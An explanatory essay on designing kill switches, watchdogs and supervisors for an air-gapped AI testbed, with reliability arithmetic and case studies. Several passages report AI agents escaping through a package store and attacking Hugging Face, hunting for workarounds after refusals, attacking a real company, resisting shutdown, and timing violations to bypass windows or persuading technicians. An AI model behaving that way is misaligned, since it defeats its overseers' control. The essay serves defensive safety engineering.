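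A watchdog's timeout determines how long a hang can last before the watchdog responds. With a timeout of one second, a robot arm moving at one metre per second can travel up to a metre after its control program hangs. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but also makes the watchdog trip on harmless delays, which can be long on AI servers. Loading a terabyte of weights can take 17 minutes, and a program that did nothing else in that time would send the watchdog no pulses. Engineers can set a long timeout during loading and shorten it before they switch on the arm.

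### From a simple timer to a question

The simplest watchdog accepts a pulse at any time before the deadline. Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, warns that a crashed program can satisfy it, because the program often keeps executing instructions and may happen to run the one that sends the pulse.

A windowed watchdog also rejects pulses that arrive too early. For example, it might accept a pulse only 0.8 to 1.2 seconds after the last one. A crashed program usually speeds up or slows down, so its pulses will probably fall outside the window. According to In Compliance Magazine, some windowed designs tolerate and count a few mistimed pulses, and a rising count can reveal a part that is slowly failing.

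A watchdog that checks only the timing of pulses can miss a program that does its work in the wrong order. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes a program that leaves a marker after each routine and sends the pulse only if all the markers are correct. A question-and-answer watchdog gives the processor a number, and the processor must return the result of a calculation on it within a set time window. A correct result shows that the processor can still do arithmetic, but a program can answer every question correctly while doing something forbidden.

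One program on a server may stop while the others continue. In Ganssle's solution, each program counts its own runs, and a separate task sends the pulse only if every count is within expected limits. A program that should run every 50 milliseconds ought to reach about 20 in a second, so a count of 3 or 300 means something is wrong. In a testbed, the programs checked this way should include the one that writes the log.

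### A stop that software cannot undo

Many processors have a watchdog built in. If it uses the processor's clock and that clock fails, the watchdog stops counting too. Ganssle therefore recommends a separate watchdog chip that has its own clock and shares nothing with the processor it monitors.

The watchdog also needs a power supply that doesn't fail when the rack's does. Engineers can wire its relay so that the rack has power only while the watchdog holds the relay closed. If the watchdog fails, the rack then shuts down instead of running unguarded, but a blown fuse in the watchdog's circuit can also end a week-long experiment.

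Software on the rack should not be able to change the watchdog's settings. On some chips a program can turn the watchdog off, while others accept new settings only once after start-up. Ganssle advises designers to assume that "runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity". He was writing about crashed programs, but a prototype with hacking skills could try to disable the watchdog deliberately.

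A stop should also stay in force until a person clears it. Ganssle saw one fail to hold on a gauge that measured hot steel by sending gamma rays through it. When the gauge's software crashed, the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. An engineering executive then put his head in the path of the beam, but the crashed software was still running and made the watchdog reopen the shutter.

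A reset may restart the main processor but leave other devices in whatever state the faulty program put them, so Ganssle wants it to cover every connected device. *Watchdog Timers* (Murphy and Barr, 2001) adds that failed hardware can make a system reset forever, and suggests giving up after a fixed number of attempts. Ganssle gives the example of a product that was resetting up to several thousand times a second, although its owners had noticed only that it responded slowly.

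For an air-gapped testbed, the fixed number should probably be one. An unexplained timeout may be evidence of something the prototype did, and restarting the rack can erase the memory that staff need to examine. Unlike a spacecraft, which has to keep working without a technician, a laboratory can leave its rack stopped until morning.

### What the coverage figures mean

Engineers measure a check like this by its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that it detects. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, uses three levels: low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). Analog Devices lists the highest level that the standard allows for each type of watchdog. The last column of this table assumes 10 dangerous faults per million hours of operation:

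| Type | What it checks | Maximum coverage | Undetected faults per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, with its own clock | The pulse is not late | Low, 60% | 4 |
| Windowed, with its own clock | The pulse is neither late nor early | Medium, 90% | 1 |
| Timing and order combined | The right steps ran in the right order and on time | High, 99% | 0.1 |
| Question-and-answer | The processor can still calculate | Not listed separately | Depends on tests |

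The rate of undetected faults is the fault rate times the share that the watchdog misses. For the simple type, this is 10 × 0.4 = 4 per million hours. One machine takes about 114 years to run for a million hours, so a single rack may never have such a fault. A data centre with 1,000 machines reaches a million hours in six weeks, and simple watchdogs would miss about four dangerous faults in that time.

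These levels are maximums, and buying the right chip doesn't guarantee them. Analog Devices, which sells watchdog chips, suggests that question-and-answer designs can do better than the listed types. It also says that only deliberately inserting faults can validate a coverage claim for a design outside the standard's list. A laboratory can run a small version of this test by freezing one program, slowing another, and checking whether the rack stops.

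The watchdog itself can fail, and nobody will notice while the software is healthy. According to an Analog Devices blog post, the machine-safety standard IEC 62061 requires either that the diagnostics be as dependable as the safety function they check, or that somebody test them every two years, assuming the safety function is fully tested every ten. A testbed team can test its watchdog much more often by withholding the pulse before every run. This takes minutes and also checks the relay and its wiring.

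### Two spacecraft and a car

Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997 and later began to reset itself. *What really happened on Mars?*, by Reeves, who led the spacecraft's software team, explains why. Eight times a second, a high-priority task distributed data from the instruments and another task set up the next round of traffic. The distribution task sometimes needed a lock that a low-priority weather task was holding. Medium-priority tasks kept interrupting the weather task, so it couldn't release the lock, and the distribution task missed its deadline. The set-up task detected this and reset the computer.

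The resets kept the mission going with modest disruption. Pathfinder kept the data it had already collected, but the rest of that day's planned work had to wait until the next day. The team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours and then sent up a correction. They had seen the problem before landing but couldn't reproduce it then, and they gave it low priority partly because they knew the spacecraft would recover. A good watchdog can make it easier to tolerate a known fault, which was reasonable on Mars but would be a bad habit in a testbed.

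Ganssle credits a reliable watchdog with saving Pathfinder, and Dr. Dobb's refers to "a watchdog thread". According to Reeves, the check was one software task examining another, not a separate hardware timer. It worked because the rest of the computer was still functioning.

The Clementine spacecraft had spent two months mapping the Moon when, according to NASA, a computer problem on 7 May 1994 caused a thruster to use up all its propellant. A software limit on how long the thrusters could fire froze along with the computer. Ganssle reports that the processor had a hardware watchdog, but the mission left it unused despite the lead software designer's objections. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset finally worked, but almost no fuel was left, and the mission had to give up its planned visit to an asteroid.

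Controllers had plenty of warning, since they had already needed about 16 hardware resets to revive the computer. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Clementine Mission* (1997) adds that the spacecraft launched before engineers had written and tested all its software. A hardware timer might have saved the fuel, though Ganssle notes that the software team doubted that a simple one would have caught this failure.

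NEAR, a later asteroid mission, provides better evidence for hardware. The Aerospace Corporation reports that NEAR's engineers learned from Clementine and hard-wired the limit on thruster firing. NEAR's computer crashed in a similar way and fired the thrusters thousands of times, but the hard-wired timer cut off each firing immediately, and the spacecraft survived.

Michael Barr, Murphy's co-author, testified for the plaintiffs in a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal crash involving a Toyota Camry. He criticised the throttle computer's watchdog because its pulses came from a routine triggered by a hardware timer. That routine could keep running after the throttle-control task had died, so the watchdog would not have detected the failure. The jury found Toyota liable. NASA engineers who studied Toyota's electronic throttles for the US road-safety regulator reported in 2011 that they had found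 no electronic fault that could cause the large throttle openings behind the most dangerous reported incidents. They cautioned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible.

These findings are compatible because NASA was looking for a fault that would explain the drivers' reports, while Barr criticized the watchdog for what it could miss.

### When the misbehaving program is healthy

Software can fail by stopping, or by continuing to run and doing the wrong thing. Training slides from NASA (2022) separate these failures because the first is much easier to detect. Most systems use a watchdog to detect the first. For the second, NASA suggests an independent monitor, then asks what happens if the monitor is wrong. Ganssle similarly says of ordinary bugs that no watchdog can detect a program working with corrupt data unless the corruption is bad enough to disturb how the program runs.

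A prototype that breaks a rule will usually be running normally. When OpenAI's agents got out through the package store, the machines they used were working as designed, and a watchdog on any of them would have received its pulses on time. A watchdog on the store might have reacted when the agents overloaded it, but that was more than five weeks after agents had first reached the internet.

The coverage figures, including the 99%, are shares of the hardware faults that disrupt a running program, so they don't apply to forbidden commands. Suppose a rack has 10 dangerous hardware faults per million hours, and its prototype breaks a limit once a week while running normally, or about 5,950 times in a million hours. Replacing a simple watchdog with the best type would reduce the undetected faults from 4 to 0.1 but leave all 5,950 violations undetected.

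Question-and-answer watchdogs don't solve this, because the prototype can do what it likes between questions. Catching a violation is the supervisor's job.

### A simple checker with a safe fallback

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s to supervise software that control engineers don't fully trust. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a much simpler one, which engineers can test thoroughly, is ready to take over. A small checker switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover.

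The checker therefore has to act well before anything goes wrong. Suppose a model steers a robot arm at up to one metre per second, and a technician works nearby. The checker looks at the arm every 0.05 seconds, the brake takes 0.1 seconds to engage, and it then slows the arm by two metres per second every second. The distance needed is:

speed × (checking interval + brake delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)
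= 1 × 0.15 + 1 ÷ 4 = 0.40 metres

The checker must hand over control when the arm is still 40 centimetres from the technician's space. It needs the arm's position and speed, but not the model's reason for moving the arm.

Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which engineers turn each hazard into limits on quantities such as speed and timing, written separately from the rules that control the machine. A gate lets the controller's commands through for one cycle at a time, and only after the checks have passed. If the monitor crashes, the gate should stay shut.

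This approach is harder to use with a model that writes and runs programs. An engineer can calculate the arm's stopping distance from physics, but there is no similar formula for a program the model has just written. A supervisor can restrict which files the program changes and which machines it contacts, but it usually can't predict everything the program will do, and it can't undo a command that deletes the only copy of a file.

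A safe fallback is also less obvious for a software agent than for the arm, where it may be to brake and hold still. The supervisor can pause the model, refuse further commands and preserve its files. That works for most research tasks, but a pause halfway through a firmware update could leave a machine unable to start. The laboratory needs to identify such tasks beforehand and do them without the prototype.

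### Supervisors behind a hardware boundary

*Airlock* runs an agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines on the same computer to keep the agent from taking over the supervisor. Hardware and firmware prevent each virtual machine from reading the other's private memory. The agent's virtual machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so all its file and network requests must go through the supervisor's virtual machine, which checks them against a policy.

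The agent gets fake passwords, which the supervisor replaces with real ones only in approved requests. The supervisor also sends its log to an outside ledger, where entries can be added but can't be changed. A new secure web connection has to wait until the ledger has recorded it. An agent that later took over the supervisor could write false entries but couldn't alter the earlier ones. An air-gapped laboratory would need its own ledger inside the room, since Airlock's is a cloud service.

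The paper states the limits of this protection, which assumes that the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine are sound. The protection doesn't cover physical attacks, remove every hidden channel, or stop an agent from misusing a service that the policy allows. OpenAI's package store was such a service, so a policy that allowed access to it would have let agents start the same attack through Airlock.

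Airlock seems to add little delay. In tests on 12 agent tasks, each run six times, it raised the average time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Adding the ledger brought the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above the time without Airlock. Most of that time was spent waiting for the model, which ran on OpenAI's servers, whereas an air-gapped testbed runs its model on site. The tests also didn't cover a supervisor that had to control the accelerators. Processors with the required security features weren't on sale yet, so the researchers used a small board that imitated them in software. The timings are therefore approximate, and the case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design.

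A supervisor could also run on separate hardware, such as Nvidia's BlueField, a data processing unit that has its own processor and handles a server's network traffic. Nvidia launched Sentry, a security product for BlueField, on 28 September 2026, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Spectro Cloud, a software company that is building Sentry into its product, claims that Sentry watches an agent's traffic and behaviour from outside the server and stops an agent that oversteps, "even if it escapes its sandbox". Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* reports the claim but cites no independent test.

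The idea behind Sentry is sound because an agent that takes over the server's operating system would still have to break into a second computer. The Airlock paper proposes moving its own supervisor to such a device. But the device has its own firmware to sign and update, and it can block only what passes through it, so it may not stop an agent from damaging files on the server's own disk. Before relying on a product like this, a laboratory should deliberately take over a test server and check whether the device still enforces the policy.

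### Missed violations and false alarms

A supervisor can miss violations and flag permitted commands, and even a small error rate matters when a model issues many commands. Suppose a model issues 50,000 commands a day, five of which break a limit, and the supervisor catches 99% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted commands. The supervisor will raise about 55 alarms a day, about 50 of them false. If every alarm stopped the run, work would stop every 26 minutes on average.

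If the supervisor ended the run at every doubtful command, researchers would soon ask for a less sensitive one. It should instead refuse doubtful commands and end the run only for something serious. Refusals can still encourage a persistent model to look for another way, as OpenAI's agent did in September. The supervisor should therefore treat a series of refusals as an alarm, even if each refused command looks harmless.

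The chance of missing a violation also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the supervisor, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because a command that the supervisor misjudges once will probably get through every time, and a capable prototype may work out which commands get through.

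A second supervisor can help, depending on how the laboratory combines the two. Suppose each misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted commands, and their mistakes are independent. If either can stop a command, they miss only 1% of violations, but false alarms almost double. If both must agree to stop a command, false alarms nearly disappear, but they miss 19% of violations. For dangerous tests, either one should be able to stop a command, despite the extra interruptions.

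### Faults that the supervisor shares

The calculation for two supervisors is wrong if they make the same mistakes. The Aerospace Corporation describes an extreme example from the rocket Ariane 501. Its software contained a calculation left over from Ariane 4 that the new rocket didn't need. On the new flight path, this calculation produced a number too large for the program to handle. The control system mistook this for a hardware fault, shut down the active controller and switched to the backup. The backup immediately hit the same error and shut down too, and the rocket destroyed itself.

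An AI supervisor built from the same model as the prototype has a similar weakness, because it may misjudge the same cases. It also reads the prototype's text, which could mislead it. A simple program with fixed limits is harder to mislead, but it handles only the cases its programmers anticipated. Using both makes sense, provided the AI can add restrictions but can't lift those set by the simple program.

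A supervisor can also fail because it relies on the same false assumption about its surroundings as the prototype. In the tests at Irregular, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. A supervisor that checked targets by name would have approved the attack, but one that checked IP addresses against a list of the laboratory's own machines would have blocked it.

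A watchdog is still useful if it guards the supervisor rather than the prototype. If the supervisor crashes, its pulses stop and the watchdog stops the rack, much as Guillotine shuts down when its heartbeats stop. But a supervisor that has loaded an empty list of rules will keep sending pulses while approving every command. To catch this, a laboratory could extend the question-and-answer method. The watchdog would send the supervisor sample commands, some of them forbidden, and treat it as working only if its verdicts were correct. The samples must never reach the machines that would carry them out, and the test won't detect the absence of a rule that nobody thought to write.

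## How reliable is an external kill switch?

A watchdog or a supervisor can signal a stop, but the prototype stops only if a switch works. In the imagined laboratory this is the corridor switch, which a person can also operate by hand. Engineers have a standard way to estimate how often such a switch will fail by chance. The estimate doesn't cover other kinds of failure, and even a switch that works may leave something running.

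### What the switch cuts

Cutting the rack's power stops the model and every program it has started there. It also erases the working memory, which staff might have used to find out what the model was doing, and it may leave a file half-written. The weights and anything the model saved remain on the disks. If the model saved a program that runs at start-up, it will run when the power returns, so staff should restart the rack from a clean drive. Copies of the model on other racks keep running unless the switch cuts their power too.

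Cutting the data links preserves the memory and is easy to reverse, so staff can do it on a weaker suspicion. The model can then no longer send commands to a robot or another machine, but it can still delete files on its own disks, and any job it has already sent elsewhere will continue.

Stopping computation on the accelerators halts the model and preserves the contents of memory. However, programs that the model wrote may keep running on the server's CPUs. This kind of stop also depends on circuits or firmware in the chips, whereas a breaker works whatever state the chips are in.

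If the prototype steers a robot, staff can cut the power to the actuators, the motors and valves that move it. The model's commands then no longer have any effect, even though it keeps issuing them. A robot arm may still move because of its momentum, its weight, or energy stored in springs or compressed air. Many robots therefore have brakes that a spring closes when the power goes off.

After a suspected violation, staff in the imagined laboratory could first disconnect the data links and actuators and pause the computation, so that they could examine the memory. If the pause didn't take effect within a few seconds, they would cut the power and accept losing the evidence in memory.

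### Immediate and controlled stops

Machine builders face a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. The US standard NFPA 79 has the same three, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. Neither standard was written with AI in mind, so the last column here is only an analogy:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for a rack |
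|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power immediately | Open the breaker |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the actuators lose power | Save the memory, then open the breaker |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, and the power stays on | Pause the model and leave the rack on |

A Category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, is the simplest kind, but it doesn't always stop the machine soonest. Suppose an arm without brakes is moving at one metre per second, and friction slows it by half a metre per second every second. If it loses power, it coasts for a metre (speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)). If its motors can slow it four times as quickly as friction does, a controlled stop takes only 25 centimetres. But a controlled stop needs working motors and a working controller, so a separate timer should cut the power shortly after the stop command, whether or not the arm has stopped.

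Schneider Electric says the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Control Design treats emergency stops as category 1, while the *Product manual* for the IRC5 robot controller covers both category 0 and category 1, and owners can change the setting. According to Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), both categories of stop must work in every operating mode, category 0 must have priority, and a stop must override a start. A testbed should follow the same rules. No maintenance mode should disable the corridor switch, and no program should be able to turn the rack back on while the switch is off.

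A controlled stop has an extra drawback when the machine is a computer, because the model can keep issuing commands while staff save the memory before the power goes off. At 50,000 commands a day, a 30-second save allows about 17 more commands. The supervisor should therefore refuse all commands as soon as the stop begins.

Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* points out that an emergency stop is a "complementary protective measure" under the machinery rules, so the machine still needs guards and other primary protection. A kill switch for a prototype is also a backup, since the harm may be complete before anyone uses it.

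### When the switch loses its own power

Like the watchdog's relay, the kill switch should stop the rack if it loses its own power or signal. An electromagnet holds the rack's contacts closed against a spring. Pressing the button cuts the current to the electromagnet, as does a broken wire or blown fuse, and the spring then opens the contacts.

A remote switch can rely on a regular signal, like Guillotine's heartbeats, and trip when the signal stops. A switch that waits for a "stop" message is more dangerous because damage to its cable has no visible effect until someone sends the message and it fails to arrive.

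Even this design doesn't remove every dangerous fault, because the spring can't open contacts that have welded together.

### The arithmetic for one switch and for two

Staff can find welded contacts with a proof test, in which they operate the switch and check that the rack really loses power. Until the next test, the fault stays hidden. Suppose hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, and staff test the switch every T hours. A fault will on average occur halfway between two tests and stay hidden for T/2 hours. Multiplying this by the fault rate gives the average probability of failure on demand:

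λT ÷ 2

If there is one such fault per million hours and staff test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the result is about 0.0044, or one failure in roughly 230 attempts. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also describe this quantity as the average share of a test interval during which the device is out of action, which here is 38 hours a year. Most switches would have no fault in a given year, but one that did fail could stay out of action for months.

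A second switch in series helps because either one can cut the power. If their faults are independent, the chance that both develop one between the same two tests is about (λT)². When both do, the second fault occurs on average two-thirds of the way through the interval, leaving both switches faulty for the last third. The average probability of failure is therefore (λT)² ÷ 3, or about 0.000026.

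Real switches share some causes of failure, such as a power surge or an installer's mistake. Engineers use β for the share of faults that affect both switches at once. The remaining faults are independent, so the formula becomes:

((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

With a β of 10%, the independent faults contribute about 0.00002 and the shared faults about 0.00044, so shared faults account for more than 95% of the total of about 0.00046. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (61508 Association, 2024) gives a longer formula that also includes repair times and the faults that diagnostics detect, and omitting these produces the short version.

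IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), for safety functions that people need no more than about once a year. Each level requires a probability ten times lower than the one before:

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Average hours a year out of action | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch, yearly test | 0.0044 | 38 | SIL 2 (0.001 to 0.01) |
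| Two switches, yearly tests, no shared faults | 0.000026 | 0.2 | SIL 4 (0.00001 to 0.0001) |
| Two switches, yearly tests, 10% shared faults | 0.00046 | 4 | SIL 3 (0.0001 to 0.001) |
| One switch, monthly test | 0.00037 | 3 | SIL 3 |

A laboratory that ignored shared faults would rate its pair of switches one band too high. The number alone isn't enough for the rating, because the standard also requires measures against design mistakes, which λ doesn't include.

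One switch with a monthly test does slightly better than two with yearly tests, and costs less. If a laboratory buys a second switch, making the two different would help more than making each switch's independent faults rarer, which would hardly change the total. Lowering β from 10% to 2%, perhaps with switches from different manufacturers on separate cables, would reduce the total from 0.00046 to about 0.00011.

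Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish sudden shocks from stress that builds up over time. A surge might weld both sets of contacts at once, while a hot cabinet might ruin them months apart. Testing the two switches alternately, one every six months, helps with both kinds. Each switch still gets one test a year, but a shared fault can stay hidden for at most six months instead of twelve. If staff check the other switch whenever they find a fault in one, the total falls to about 0.00023.

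### When the test misses something

*Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* points out that the short formula is correct only if every test finds every fault and staff then repair each one properly. Real tests are often less thorough. A technician may press the button, hear the relay click and tick the form without measuring whether the rack has lost power. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls the failures that an incomplete test misses "residual".

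Suppose a yearly test of one switch finds 90% of dangerous faults, and the other 10% stay hidden until staff replace the switch after ten years. The average probability of failure almost doubles, from 0.0044 with a perfect yearly test to 0.0083. Repeating the imperfect test every month lowers it only to 0.0047, which is still worse than a perfect test once a year. Staff should therefore make sure that the test measures the power at the rack before they test more often.

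If the laboratory misses two yearly tests in a row, T becomes three years and the probability of failure rises to 0.013, which is in the SIL 1 range. This can easily happen when a test would interrupt a long training run. A short test between runs is easier to keep up than an annual test that halts all work.

### Bypasses, second supplies and false trips

Contacts usually weld because a large current has melted their surfaces. Some safety relays have a second set of contacts mechanically linked to the main ones. If the main contacts stick, the second set indicates the fault and the circuit will not restart. This reveals the fault the next time the switch operates, without waiting for a formal test.

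A technician may also bypass the switch with a wire during a repair and forget to remove it. If the wire stays in place for one week a year, the rack has no kill switch 1.9% of the time, more than four times the contribution of all the random faults in the single-switch example. People will eventually forget a bypass if the only precaution is a note in a logbook, so a laboratory should keep it under a lock whose key also prevents the rack from running a prototype. The laboratory should also test the switch after every repair.

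The switch also has to cut every power supply. Servers often have two power units on separate circuits so that they can keep working if one fails. Opening the breaker on only one circuit would therefore leave the server running. A backup battery connected between the switch and the rack would also keep it running. Staff may add a second power unit or a battery years after the laboratory installed its kill switch, and the original test certificate won't show the change.

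False trips lead people to disable safety devices. If each switch stops the rack without cause once a year, a pair will ruin two experiments a year. Someone who has twice lost a week's work may decide that a bypass is worth the risk.

One remedy is to install three switches and wire them so that the rack stops only when at least two of them trip. A single false trip then doesn't interrupt the experiment. With the figures used above, the 61508 Association's formula gives a probability of failure of about 0.00050, slightly higher than the 0.00046 for two switches. The contribution from independent faults triples but remains small, and shared faults still account for most of the total. The third switch costs money and adds wiring that an installer can get wrong, so this arrangement makes sense mainly for long experiments.

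### What happened when software replaced hardware

The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam, as well as mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware.

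Eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. An older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that contributed to two of the accidents, in Tyler, Texas. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The error hurt no Therac-20 patients, and nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents.

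This comparison is unusually good evidence for hardware protection, because the same mistake existed in machines with and without it. The two machines also differed in other ways, so it isn't a clean experiment. Leveson and Turner also warn that blaming an accident on a single cause is usually a serious mistake. One person had written the software, with very little documentation, and AECL repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After the first overdose in Tyler, the hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, four days before the second overdose.

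AECL had also done a safety analysis in 1983. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification, and left out software errors on the assumption that extensive testing had reduced them. The company's quality assurance manager later said that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained to users that he meant 2,700 hours of use. A kill switch's figure of 0.0044 is much more believable, but it would be just as misleading if software that nobody had analysed could keep the power on.

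AECL recalled the Therac-25 machines in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. A laboratory can check for this by tracing the wires from the corridor button to the breaker. If they pass through a building-management computer or a server's remote-management controller, the switch depends on software.

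### Switches inside the chip

Some researchers want to put the kill switch in the accelerator itself. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a design for a small circuit in graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of accelerator. To trigger the circuit, a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte encrypted message. The circuit scans the data that the processor writes to memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the model. When the message appears, the circuit uses a secret key stored on the chip to check that it is genuine and a counter to reject copies of old messages. If the message passes both checks, the circuit disables the processor or slows it down.

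Forzani wrote the design as a detailed circuit description for two GPU platforms, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, but did not make a chip. He confirmed that the design accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched correctly between its states. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be about one microsecond at 1.41 gigahertz, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Noticing a violation and sending the message would take far longer. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

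Forzani also tried to hide the message from the model by encoding it in ordinary-looking sentences that only a full language model can decode. This worked less well, because he found that a statistical check on how predictable the text is can reveal the sentences, and that the decoding program looks different from normal use of the model. He lists both as problems for future work. A laboratory that owns its rack can avoid them by running a dedicated wire to the switch, because it then has no message to hide.

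A more basic weakness is that the circuit acts only when a message arrives. If the monitor crashes or the message gets lost, the processor keeps running.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, which Forzani co-wrote, proposes slowing a processor instead of stopping it. A companion thesis, Malek's *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), developed one of the methods, which limits how much of the processor's fast shared memory is available at once. In simulations of an A100, cutting a single resource to one-eighth lowered performance by up to 80%, so the same work could take up to five times as long. The slowdown settled within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. The paper equates 80,000 cycles with about 50 milliseconds, but at the clock speed it gives, they would last about 57 microseconds.

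The effect also depends on what the model is doing. Adding delay to one of the processor's caches made text generation 80% slower but prompt reading only 3% slower. A throttle would therefore need several controls.

The argument for throttling a chip instead of shutting it down is much weaker for a testbed than for a shared data centre. In a data centre, a full shutdown disrupts everyone else who uses the chip, and is too drastic when nobody is sure there is a threat. A testbed rack runs only the prototype, so an unnecessary stop wastes some research time, while a throttled model can still delete the only copy of a file.

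In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a switch that stops the chip when permission runs out. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. A block starts with an allowance of zero. To get more, it generates a random number, and an outside authority returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it permits and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

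The random number makes an old licence useless. An attacker would also have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. But thousands of identical blocks would share any design flaw, as two identical switches do, so he suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

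Petrie's main concern is stolen or smuggled chips, and this affects how quickly the switch works. He suggests licences could last for days so that a broken connection to the authority doesn't stop legitimate work. If a laboratory issued one-day licences and then stopped renewing them, a prototype might keep running for up to a day. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but cause more false stops. A breaker is a faster and simpler way to shut down a rack in the same building.

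None of these designs is available to buy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls Petrie's the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch but describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. It also quotes his warning that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture. Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they create single points of failure that hostile parties could exploit. Nvidia has a commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable, since someone who stole the keys to such a switch could disable or unlock a great many chips. The objection doesn't apply to a breaker that the owner installs in one building.

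### When the prototype can influence the switch

The formulas hold only if the switch is as likely to be working when staff need it as at any other time. This is a fair assumption for a crashed program or a jammed robot, but it may be false for a prototype that can find out about the switch or affect it. Suppose staff bypass the switch for a week of repairs and keep the maintenance schedule on a computer that the prototype can read. A violation at a random time that year would have about a 1 in 52 chance of falling in that week, but a prototype that waited for the repairs could act while the switch was bypassed.

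Models sometimes resist being stopped. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models complied with shutdown requests in every scenario. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that clearer instructions removed the resistance in an earlier experiment.

A shutdown request sent to the model as text works only if the model complies, but a breaker can cut the power without its cooperation. If no wire or program connects the rack to the switch's control circuit, the model can't block the stop, delay it or falsely report that it has happened. The switch's reliability figures then become meaningful again, because its remaining faults have little to do with the prototype's goals. The laboratory should also keep test dates, repair records and the switch's status on machines or paper that the prototype can't read.

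Physical separation doesn't stop a prototype from influencing the people who use the switch. The prototype could persuade a technician to leave a bypass in place, or behave so that nobody sees a reason to press the button. The formulas leave out both possibilities.

Staff can test the separation directly by giving an engineer full control of all the software on the rack, asking them to keep the rack running by any means the software allows, and then pressing the switch. If the rack stays on, the laboratory has found a connection missing from its wiring plan. If it shuts off, the switch has passed a harder test than usual, but only against the methods this engineer thought of.

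## Who decides to cut the power, and can they act in time?

Even a very reliable kill switch does nothing until somebody presses it. First someone has to notice a problem, judge that it is serious, and have the authority to stop the run. All of this has to happen before the harm does:

detection + judgement + authority + action < time until the harm is done

Suppose the prototype in the imagined laboratory starts copying its weights to a drive that it has no permission to use. At one gigabyte a second, a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. The table compares an automatic stop with a decision by a person on call, using made-up but plausible times:

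| Step | Automatic stop | Person on call |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Judgement | 1 second | 5 minutes to respond, 15 to read the logs |
| Authority | None needed, because staff set the rule beforehand | 10 minutes to reach a manager |
| Action | 1 second | 2 minutes to reach the corridor switch |
| Total | 4 seconds | About 32 minutes |

The automatic stop comes when the prototype has copied 0.4% of the weights, while the person arrives a quarter of an hour after the copy is complete. At 50,000 commands a day, the prototype can also run two or three more commands before the automatic stop, or about 1,100 more before the person stops it.

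A faster switch would barely help the person, who spends most of the 32 minutes reading logs and finding a manager. If the laboratory lets whoever is on call stop the run first and investigate afterwards, the total falls to seven minutes, and less than half of the weights have been copied by then. The only drawback is that some stops will be unnecessary.

### Forty days at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios and OpenAI's incident report, an internal team noticed the agents' message board and their forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI took the package store offline 40 days later, counting from 26 May.

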